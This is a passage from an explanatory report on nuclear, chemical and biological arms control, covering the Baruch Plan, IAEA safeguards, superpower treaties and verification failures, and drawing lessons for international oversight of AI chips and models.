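The best-supported cause of the plan's failure is Stalin's determination to have a bomb. He launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Historians also doubt that he feared an arms race, since he expected to catch up or to compensate with larger conventional forces. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up a Soviet bomb. His recollection is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the date of the programme. Gromyko added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons", so Gromyko thought both sides were an obstacle.

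There is also good evidence that the Americans were reluctant. Baruch's team preferred no deal to a weaker one, because they believed that without a deal the United States would stay dominant for decades. American officials overestimated both the size of their lead and how long it would last. The expectation of a long lead owed much to General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, who usually said the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. Bush and the chemist James Conant had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules kept most officials from hearing such disagreement. Groves was also secretly trying to buy up the world's uranium, and by December 1945 he claimed to control 97 percent of its output. A military plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs, but the country had about seven at the end of that year.

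The veto received the most public attention but probably mattered least. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war over it whatever the Security Council decided, so abolishing the veto would have gained Baruch little. Moscow's deeper worry was that it would always be outvoted. Skobel'tsyn expected any international authority to be American in practice. In a later UN debate, the Soviet delegate Andrei Vyshinsky called the proposed body a trust that the United States would dominate through its majority, according to a report held by the National Library of New Zealand. Keeping the veto on punishment would not have removed this objection, because the majority would still have regularly decided where to build plants and who received fuel.

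Mutual distrust helps to explain the timing. In early 1946 the press revealed a Soviet spy ring, and Moscow missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran. Truman had been interested in international control but lost hope by the middle of the year. After that, both governments negotiated largely for propaganda. Historians disagree about how much the spying changed American policy. The quarrels of 1946 also cannot explain Stalin's crash programme to build an atomic bomb, which he had ordered the previous summer.

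Inspection also threatened Soviet security directly. A survey of mines and plants would have shown American planners which targets to bomb, and they lacked the intelligence to choose those targets themselves. American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine monitoring that would have given Washington enough information without seeming to Moscow like a threat to its existence. Stalin approved inspection bodies in November, but this weakens the security explanation only slightly, because he never had to let an inspector in.

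Baruch's changes to Acheson's plan probably reduced an already small chance of agreement. Acheson's version was certainly less provocative, but it too required the Soviet Union to reveal its facilities and let the United States keep its bombs until the last stage. *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (Chace 1996) suggests, however, that the Cold War might not have happened if Acheson had succeeded.

### What writers on AI take from the plan

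Zaidi and Dafoe find the plan partly encouraging because it shows that a frightening technology can turn radical ideas into official policy. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites the Atomic Development Authority, one of several plans for joint ownership, as a precedent for a body that would hold dangerous AI technology. By contrast, *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, treats the plan's failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would serve humanity. The Signore Galilei blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly, and notes that a much weaker agency, the IAEA, did follow in 1957.

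The 1946 design is difficult to transfer to AI because it depended on uranium. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent, but a data centre that serves customers may look much like one that trains a forbidden model. Inspectors would again have to establish what the owner was doing, which the 1946 design was meant to make unnecessary. Only an authority that owned all the large data centres could treat the existence of any other as a violation. Companies would also lose far more under such an authority than in 1946, when governments paid for nearly all nuclear work.

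According to Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that rivals cannot be expected to see a plan as fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage. They think the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

Wallace told Truman that the United States was asking the Soviet Union to show its only two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium reserves, before deciding whether to go on with the game. In its first detailed attack on the plan, *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why America should go on making bombs during most of the transition. An American study of the period, in an archive kept by the human rights group ICAAD, concluded that the United States could not press for control of the bomb and hope to keep its own advantage.

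This evidence shows that the plan looked unfair, but not that a fairer one would have succeeded, because the order of stages had to satisfy both Moscow and Washington.

### Who gives up its lead first

The game of restraint and racing shows why the order of stages was hard to settle. When concessions come in sequence, the side that moves second can accept the other's concession and withhold its own, for a payoff of 4 for racing alone instead of 3 for mutual restraint. It will keep its word only if withholding also brings it a loss of at least 1.

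Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had good reason to go first. Baruch's plan had the United States move second, and no one could have punished the only country with atomic bombs if it then failed to follow through. Gromyko's plan had the Soviet Union move second, and without inspectors no one could have been sure that it had stopped its programme.

Splitting the bargain into smaller exchanges helps in theory. Suppose the two sides make ten equal exchanges, each carrying a tenth of the payoffs. A side that cheats on one exchange gains 0.1, but its rival then stops cooperating. The cheater loses 0.2 on every remaining exchange, because mutual racing is worth 1 in the full bargain and mutual cooperation is worth 3. A side therefore gains overall by cheating only on the last exchange, where a penalty of 0.1 is enough to prevent it.

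In 1946 the concessions could not be divided neatly into steps. The United States could have dismantled its bombs one at a time, but it would have kept the knowledge to rebuild them faster than the Soviet Union could build its first. And once the Soviet Union had revealed where its mines were, it could not have taken the information back.

The calculation also assumes that both sides prefer mutual restraint to an arms race. Most of the evidence suggests that Stalin wanted a Soviet bomb more than a world without bombs, in which case no order of stages would have won him over. Fairness was probably necessary for an agreement, but not sufficient. Zaidi and Dafoe's list of changes that might have allowed an agreement includes a more accommodating Soviet leadership, fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia, and equal military power, but not a better sequence of stages.

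An AI pause would raise the same difficulty, because the leading state would keep its existing models. A plan that opened Chinese data centres to inspectors at once and lifted American chip controls at the end would put Beijing in the same position as Moscow in 1946. Lifting the controls first would require Washington to trust a rival it could not yet check. Waiting until the two countries are level might make a deal look fairer, but Gan's model suggests that closely matched rivals need the most monitoring.

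AI has one advantage over the nuclear case in that governments can make some concessions in small steps. Washington could license chip exports in batches while Beijing opened data centres to inspection one at a time, and either could stop if the other did. But delivered chips would be hard to recover, and the exchange would still depend on both governments preferring restraint to racing.

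## Nuclear inspections and the treaties behind them

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a small part of the power that the Baruch Plan would have given to a world authority. It inspects civilian nuclear sites but owns no mines or weapons plants. Advocates of AI supervision cite it more often than any other body. Hatz notes that Sam Altman and colleagues at OpenAI called for a similar body in 2023. But the IAEA has compulsory powers only over states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union restrained each other through separate treaties, under which each sent its own inspectors to the other's bases.

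### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a nuclear device before 1967, may keep their weapons. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that promise. In return, these states get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. No inspector checks whether the five powers keep their promise, and it has no deadline. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty.

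Some proposals for AI copy this exchange. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), which Hatz reviews, member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together withhold essential inputs such as chips from states that stay out. Hatz also reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues object that a club of advanced states could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, a complaint many states make about the NPT.

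### How safeguards work

A state begins by declaring how much nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. It also gives the agency the design of each plant, and inspectors compare the design with the building, because an undeclared pipe could carry material past the measuring points. The operator then keeps accounts, much as a bank does. Inspectors visit to weigh, count and sample the material, and they calculate what is missing:

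unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 540 kg. Then 60 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, or the instruments may have been slightly wrong. With a measurement error of 1 percent on 8,000 kg, a gap of 80 kg would be normal. IAEA (2022), the agency's safeguards glossary, sets the amount of plutonium from which a bomb cannot be ruled out at 8 kg, so a gap of 80 kg could be ten bombs' worth. Japan's Rokkasho plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, is designed to handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year.

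The accounts are even less useful for detecting theft than this comparison suggests. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 80 kg and follows a normal distribution, and the agency will tolerate a false alarm in only one honest year out of twenty. It then has to ignore any gap below about 132 kg. If someone steals 8 kg, the chance of an alarm is 6 percent, compared with 5 percent if nobody steals anything. A thief would have to take about 263 kg to face a 95 percent chance of detection.

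If the balance is drawn up every month, only about 667 kg passes through between balances, so the error falls to about 6.7 kg and the chance of noticing a sudden theft of 8 kg rises to about one in three. Monthly balances also produce a false alarm every 20 months on average. If a thief instead took two thirds of a kilogram each month, the monthly chance of an alarm would drop back to 6 percent. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* traces this criticism of large plants to a 1990 paper by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and argues that the agency should not neglect basic accounting in favour of newer methods.

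Critics also think 8 kg is too high. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, estimated that a 20-kiloton bomb needs 6 kg of plutonium if its makers have little skill and 3 kg if they have a lot, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. At 3 kg each, the 80 kg gap would be enough for 26 bombs.

The agency therefore doesn't rely on accounts alone. Inspectors put seals on containers. A broken seal shows that somebody opened the container, and an intact one means inspectors don't have to weigh the contents again. Cameras record what happens between visits. The agency visits more often when the material could be turned into a weapon faster, about once a month for separated plutonium and once a year for the low-enriched uranium in fresh reactor fuel. Most reactors are much easier to check than a plant like Rokkasho, because their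 fuel arrives in sealed assemblies that inspectors can count.

When the figures do not add up, the agency asks the state to explain. If it remains dissatisfied, its director general reports to the 35-state Board of Governors. The board can vote that a state is in non-compliance, and under the agency's statute it "shall report" such a finding to the UN Security Council. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out that in practice the board chooses when a breach is serious enough to report and how long to wait. The Security Council can then order sanctions if nine of its fifteen members agree and none of the five permanent members uses its veto. Those five are also the states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons.

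### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq passed its IAEA inspections throughout the 1980s. Inspectors checked its accounts of declared nuclear material, from which they could learn almost nothing about material it had not declared. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the IAEA visited regularly, in buildings that the agency had no routine right to enter.

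The agency responded in 1997 by adopting the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must report on its uranium mines, its nuclear research and its manufacture of enrichment equipment, and let inspectors into many more places, often at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors may also wipe surfaces for dust, because a few particles of highly enriched uranium can reveal work that finished years earlier. The protocol is voluntary, and more than 130 states have brought it into force.

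Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the older safeguards system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites, while safeguards with the Additional Protocol have had no known major failure. However, a successful deception would not appear in the record. Baker also counts only a few attempts at serious violations across the strongest nuclear verification systems, so their good record rests on few tests.

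Inspectors found evidence that North Korea was hiding plutonium production, but this did not stop it from building a bomb. In 1992 their samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and the board reported the case to the Security Council in 1993. North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, then suspended its departure and froze its plutonium production under a 1994 agreement with the United States. That agreement collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

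The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permits any member to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. A state can therefore build up civilian plants and expertise as a member and then leave, which is a form of breakout. Inspection deters a state only if discovery also brings a large enough penalty. North Korea was certain to be discovered, but neither China nor the United States would impose a penalty large enough to change its decision. China did not want its neighbour to collapse, and the United States did not want a war in Korea.

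### Iran

The Iranian case began as an ordinary safeguards dispute. Inspectors found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared, and the agency spent years asking for an explanation. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in.

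The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. At 60 percent, it would contain about 265 kg of the fissile isotope uranium-235. The agency's yardstick for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235 per bomb, so this would be enough for ten bombs after further enrichment. How much survived the bombing is unclear, but the agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site.

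The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, according to the text of an agency report that the Iranian news site Tabnak published in November 2026. In September 2025 Iran and the agency signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Iran cancelled it on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution. A second war began on 28 February 2026. Inspectors have since visited the Bushehr power reactor, but Iran has kept them out of the bombed sites.

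On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The last such report on Iran, in 2006, led to a series of Security Council sanctions. This time Russia and China joined Iran in stating that the decision had no legal basis, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action by the council as unlikely. The inspectors' procedures were much the same in both cases, but relations among the permanent members had changed.

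Iran offers two reasons for keeping inspectors out. Its ambassador to the IAEA said that strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", and its president said that Iran would accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement. In late November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, added that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, had told the board that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the principles of the UN Charter. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting on 19 November.

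Both sides have a case. Iran had failed to explain the uranium traces long before the strikes, so the strikes cannot excuse the original breach. But two nuclear-armed states attacked facilities under IAEA safeguards, and one of them, Israel, is not a party to the NPT. Other governments may conclude that admitting inspectors does not protect their sites and may help an enemy find them. Moscow had the same fear in 1946 about a survey of its mines. China might well worry about how an inventory of its data centres would be used in a crisis.

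In its November report, the agency said it could not verify how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is. That is not evidence that Iran has moved the material towards a weapon. Grossi proposed that Iran take "incremental steps" towards restoring access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

### Who is exempt

All the cases above concern states that had promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers have no duty under the NPT to accept safeguards. Each has volunteered some civilian plants for inspection, but chooses which ones and can keep its weapons work outside the system. The nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and the IAEA monitored none of them. About 90 percent belonged to the United States and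 Russia.

An "IAEA for AI" that kept this feature would inspect Brazil or Indonesia and leave American and Chinese laboratories alone. It might still be useful, because Washington and Beijing both have reasons to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states. Washington and Moscow worked together on the NPT in a similar way during the Cold War. But the agency would do nothing about a race between the two leading states. To cover them, it would need something that no nuclear power has ever granted the IAEA.

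### Treaties between the rivals

The superpowers started with limits that each could check from a distance. The SALT I agreements of 1972 capped missile launchers, and each side counted the other's with satellites, since a missile silo is hard to hide. But satellite images cannot show what is inside a factory or how many warheads a missile carries.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. American inspectors lived outside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what came out of the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The START treaty, signed in 1991, extended inspection to the long-range missiles and bombers that both countries relied on for deterrence. New START, signed in 2010, limited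 the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each.

New START allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year. The host first declared how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked a missile, the host's crew removed its nose cone, and the inspectors counted the warheads, which stayed under covers that hid their design. AI supervisors would need similar methods to check how a data centre uses its chips without reading its customers' data or copying its models.

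These treaties avoided the question of neutrality faced by any AI body sponsored by Washington or Beijing. The rivals inspected each other with equal rights, so neither had to trust a third party. If one side discovered a violation, it could stop complying without waiting for a Security Council vote.

Baker reports no known major failure in the inspection systems of INF, START and New START. Moderate inspection was enough partly because each side had enough warheads to destroy the other after suffering a first strike, and would have gained very little by hiding another fifty. A country that secretly trained a much stronger AI model might gain far more, if a lead in AI is as valuable as some strategists think.

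Good detection did not protect the treaties from political disputes. INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile, relying on its own intelligence, and left the treaty in 2019. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, and the inspections never resumed. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

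Washington and Moscow reportedly agreed informally to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a successor to New START, Lewis and Stein (2026) noted two days later in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. That period has passed without a new treaty. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, Russia had offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, and says it got no answer. The Trump administration insists on including China, while Russia wants the British and French arsenals to count as well.

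China has little reason to join nuclear arms control. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Equal limits at the American level would let China keep building, and limits at present levels would keep its arsenal much smaller than the other two. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In AI the positions are partly reversed, because the United States would have to negotiate over its lead in chips, and China might be the first to ask for equality.

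The NPT is under strain too. Its members review it about every five years, and on 22 May 2026 the review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. American delegates insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused it, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Russia had blocked agreement in 2022 and the United States in 2015. Negotiators had already weakened the 2026 text to save it, removing a direct call for Washington and Moscow to negotiate a successor to New START and any expression of concern about North Korea, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

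The treaty remains in force even without a review document, and delegates expressed general support for it throughout the conference. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told AP that the treaty's foundations were "cracking" because of the major powers' inaction and intransigence (*Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*, 2026).

### Nuclear material, chips and models compared

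Proposals for an IAEA for AI usually treat chips as the equivalent of uranium. The comparison works well for chips in some respects but hardly at all for AI models.

| | Uranium and plutonium | AI chips | Models and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | By weight, with measurement error | One by one | Not possible, because copies are free and identical |
| Sources | Mines in many countries, but few enrichment and reprocessing plants | A few designers and factories | Any developer with enough computing power, or anyone who obtains a copy |
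| Dangerous amount | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | No fixed number | Depends on what the model can do |
| Traces of misuse | Particles that last for years | Electricity use and heat, which look similar in lawful work | Few or none |
| Useful life | Thousands of years or more | A few years at the frontier | Until better models make it obsolete |
| After a theft | The material is missing | The chip is missing | The owner still has the original |

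Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects and can carry serial numbers, like the sealed fuel assemblies in a reactor. An inspector at a declared data centre would therefore not face Rokkasho's 80 kg gap. As with nuclear inspections in Iraq, the harder task would be finding what had not been declared. Smugglers supply part of China's stock, so exporters have already lost track of some chips. Any inspectorate would first have to establish how many advanced chips exist and who has them.

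A dangerous amount of computing is harder to define. Plutonium cannot cause a nuclear explosion below its critical mass, but computing has no such threshold, because half as many chips can do the same work in twice the time. At full speed, about 13,000 H100 chips would perform the 10^26 operations of a very large training run in 90 days, and a cheat with only 6,500 could do it in 180. Because better training methods keep lowering the number of operations needed, an AI agency would have to keep revising its equivalent of the 8 kg figure, and the members would have to renegotiate each time.

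Inspectors can also tell civilian from military uranium. Power reactors mostly use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and weapons use about 90 percent, so inspectors can infer a lot about intentions from a sample. By contrast, the same AI chips can run hospital software and train a cyberweapon on the same day. Chips do become outdated, which helps a supervisor. A hidden stockpile loses much of its value within a few years, while plutonium hidden in 1990 could still be used in a bomb.

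Nuclear safeguards offer almost no guide to controlling an AI model once it exists, because they track missing material and copying a model removes nothing. In a study of the Manhattan Project reviewed by Hatz, Ord concluded from the Soviet spying at Los Alamos that important ideas would leak even from a laboratory guarded that closely. Some researchers therefore want to supervise the training of models, which depends on large numbers of chips, rather than their later movement. This approach would miss abilities that developers add after training with much less compute.

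Baker is fairly optimistic about checking chips. States disclosed the locations of their nuclear power plants to one another, and the superpowers exchanged the locations of their missile bases, so disclosing the locations of data centres should not be impossible. Baker roughly calculates that the direct cost of inspecting large data centres would be at or below what states accepted for nuclear safeguards. The estimate assumes that the rules cover only development that needs a great deal of compute, and that engineers find secure ways to check the chips. Baker also thinks governments would be willing to spend less on inspecting AI because they treat its dangers as less urgent, although that could change.

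The strong nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA inspected research reactors before it inspected whole national industries, and the superpowers let each other inspect their intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. Baker therefore argues for starting a limited AI inspectorate early, with powers that states can expand later. Such expansion can be slow. The Additional Protocol came 27 years after the NPT entered into force, and the discovery in Iraq was needed to persuade governments to close a gap they had known about from the beginning.

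## The chemical and biological weapons conventions

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to keep nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, ban the weapons they cover for every member, including the United States, Russia and China. Both deal with dual-use industries, because a pesticide plant can make nerve agents and a vaccine laboratory can grow anthrax, but only the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors.

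### How chemical inspections work

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone intends to kill or harm people with it, whether or not it appears on a list. Inspectors cannot observe intent, so the convention also sorts the most relevant chemicals into three lists, called schedules. These largely determine which factories its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), may visit. The thresholds and notice periods below come from the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), and the inspection numbers from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

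| Category | What it covers | Sites open to routine inspection | Minimum notice | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons agents with little or no other use, such as sarin | Every declared production facility | 24 hours | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Toxic chemicals and ingredients with limited commercial use | Those handling more than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 49 |
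| Schedule 3 | Former weapons and ingredients that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene | Those producing more than 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 10 |
| Other plants | Unlisted organic chemicals | Those producing more than 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 130 |

Companies declare their production to an office of their own government, which passes the figures to the OPCW. An algorithm then selects sites to inspect by risk and by the time since the last visit. Usually two to four inspectors hear a briefing from the company, walk through the plant and compare its records with its declaration. They also look for undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals and for signs that someone has diverted listed chemicals to a banned use.

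Inspectors visit British sites that handle Schedule 2 chemicals every three or four years. Many more plants make unlisted chemicals. States have declared roughly 4,000 of them, so at 130 visits a year inspectors would reach the average plant about once every thirty years. Some of these plants have versatile equipment that could be switched to making weapons.

### Challenge inspections and managed access

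A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The accused state has no veto. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31, vote against it, according to *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, a profile by the Washington non-profit NTI.

The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the accused state at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors land. The state can then dispute the boundary of the site, but it must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival. A state that is cheating could therefore have five days to remove the evidence. To prevent this, the host must start recording vehicles leaving the site no later than 12 hours after the inspectors land, and the inspectors take over when they reach the boundary. These rules suit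 drums of nerve agent, but they would do little to stop someone from removing an AI model. Staff could carry it out on a portable drive, because inspectors may not search them as they leave, or send it over the network cables, which nobody monitors.

Managed access lets a host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit the analysis of samples to whether a listed chemical or its breakdown products are present, so that the laboratory does not learn a company's recipe. It can also ask the inspectors to pick a share of the buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is innocent, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Access for routine inspections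 is also negotiable, and in Britain government escorts help firms protect confidential information.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The United States accused Iran of violations for years without asking for one. After an attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed about 43 people in April 2018, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) examined the option, but no government took it up. An accuser may have to reveal intelligence sources and risks a retaliatory request. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim that they have cleared it. The United States has also weakened the procedure with a 1998 law that lets its president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, a right the convention gives no member. In the game of restraint and racing, a cheat's chance of being caught thus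 depends on whether a rival is willing to request an inspection, as well as on how good the inspectors are.

### Destroyed stockpiles and undeclared weapons

On 7 July 2023, at a plant in Kentucky, the United States destroyed the last munition in its chemical stockpile. The OPCW (2023) announced that this completed the destruction of all the chemical weapons members had declared, a total of 72,304 tonnes since 1997. Eight states had declared these weapons, according to NACWC, India's authority for the convention. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000. Both missed the final deadline of 2012, the United States by eleven years. Even so, the two largest military powers let an international body watch them destroy a whole class of weapons, which neither has done with nuclear arms.

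Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a nerve agent attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people by some counts. It gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which other countries destroyed, according to The New Arab's *Syria's chemical weapon stash '100 percent destroyed'*. But Syria had not declared everything, and the attacks continued. In 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had used chemical weapons in March 2017. This was the first time the organisation's staff had formally accused a member of doing so, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

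The OPCW noticed the gaps in Syria's declaration early. It has raised 26 issues since 2014 and had resolved only seven by March 2026. Progress came after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 and the new government let inspectors in. The inspectors now think that more than 100 places may have been part of the programme. In August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Evidence can be lost even under a cooperative government, as happened at a base near Aleppo. When inspectors went there in January 2026 to examine 75 suspicious cylinders, officials told them someone had taken the cylinders away a month earlier and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard.

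Russia completed the destruction of its declared stockpile in September 2017. About five months later, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a type of Soviet-developed nerve agent that was not yet on any schedule. Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, later died from the same agent. Britain holds Russian operatives responsible. It also blames Russia for poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent in 2020, and considers it highly likely that Russia killed him with the toxin epibatidine in 2024, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Russia denies all three accusations. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the Salisbury agent, but chemical analysis alone could not show who had used it. Routine inspections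 are built around kilograms and tonnes, so they would be unlikely to detect the tiny quantity a poisoner needs.

Rivalry has also affected investigations. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW team that had named the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. In 2018 the OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto, voted to have the organisation identify perpetrators itself, but this standing mandate covers only Syria. The OPCW has confirmed that battlefield samples from Ukraine contained CS, a riot control agent that the convention bans in warfare, but has not established who used it. Britain blames Russia and wants the OPCW to investigate who was responsible.

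Large members also have influence through their funding. *Iran's Araghchi Slams US for Undermining Global Chemical Weapons Watchdog* (Al-Ahed News, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the OPCW lacks about a quarter of its annual budget of 83 million euros. By October the United States had reportedly paid only a fifth of the 17 million it owed for 2026. On those figures, its unpaid dues account for about two thirds of the shortfall. The OPCW's head warned that operations, including deployments to Syria, might stop in December.

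### The biological ban and the secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate mainly because neither superpower insisted on one during the negotiations. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately because talks on chemical weapons were stuck over inspection. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969. American officials considered germs slow and unpredictable weapons and relied on nuclear arms for deterrence, so they saw little to lose from a ban without inspectors. They also doubted that anyone could verify such a ban. Moscow generally opposed inspections on its territory. Under the 1972 treaty, a member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The 189 members also exchange yearly declarations, but La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) describes these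 as voluntary.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organisation for drugs and vaccines, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly raised suspicions the next year but had no right to inspect the plant. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories.

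### The protocol that failed in 2001

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to add verification. Under the 2001 draft, states would have declared their most relevant laboratories and accepted a limited number of random visits, and a new organisation could have investigated suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that no redrafting could save it. The United States argued that the protocol would neither catch nor deter cheats, and that it would expose both American defences against biological weapons and companies' trade secrets. It also worried that the protocol would weaken export controls.

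The first argument had some force. A laboratory can destroy a culture in an autoclave before inspectors arrive, and it can switch a fermenter from making weapons to making vaccines. Biological programmes also leave records, however. In the 1990s UN inspectors in Iraq found that the country had imported about 39 tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes. In 1995 it admitted having had an offensive programme. But those inspectors had powers that came with Iraq's defeat in war, which the draft protocol would not have granted.

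The worry about biodefence was real, but it also weakened the American case. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the United States had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and planned to produce a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax, in both cases to study defences. Visits might have revealed such work to enemies, but they might also have reassured other countries about its purpose. China, Iran and Pakistan also wanted changes to the draft protocol, so American opposition wasn't the only obstacle.

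### Talks on the biological convention in 2026

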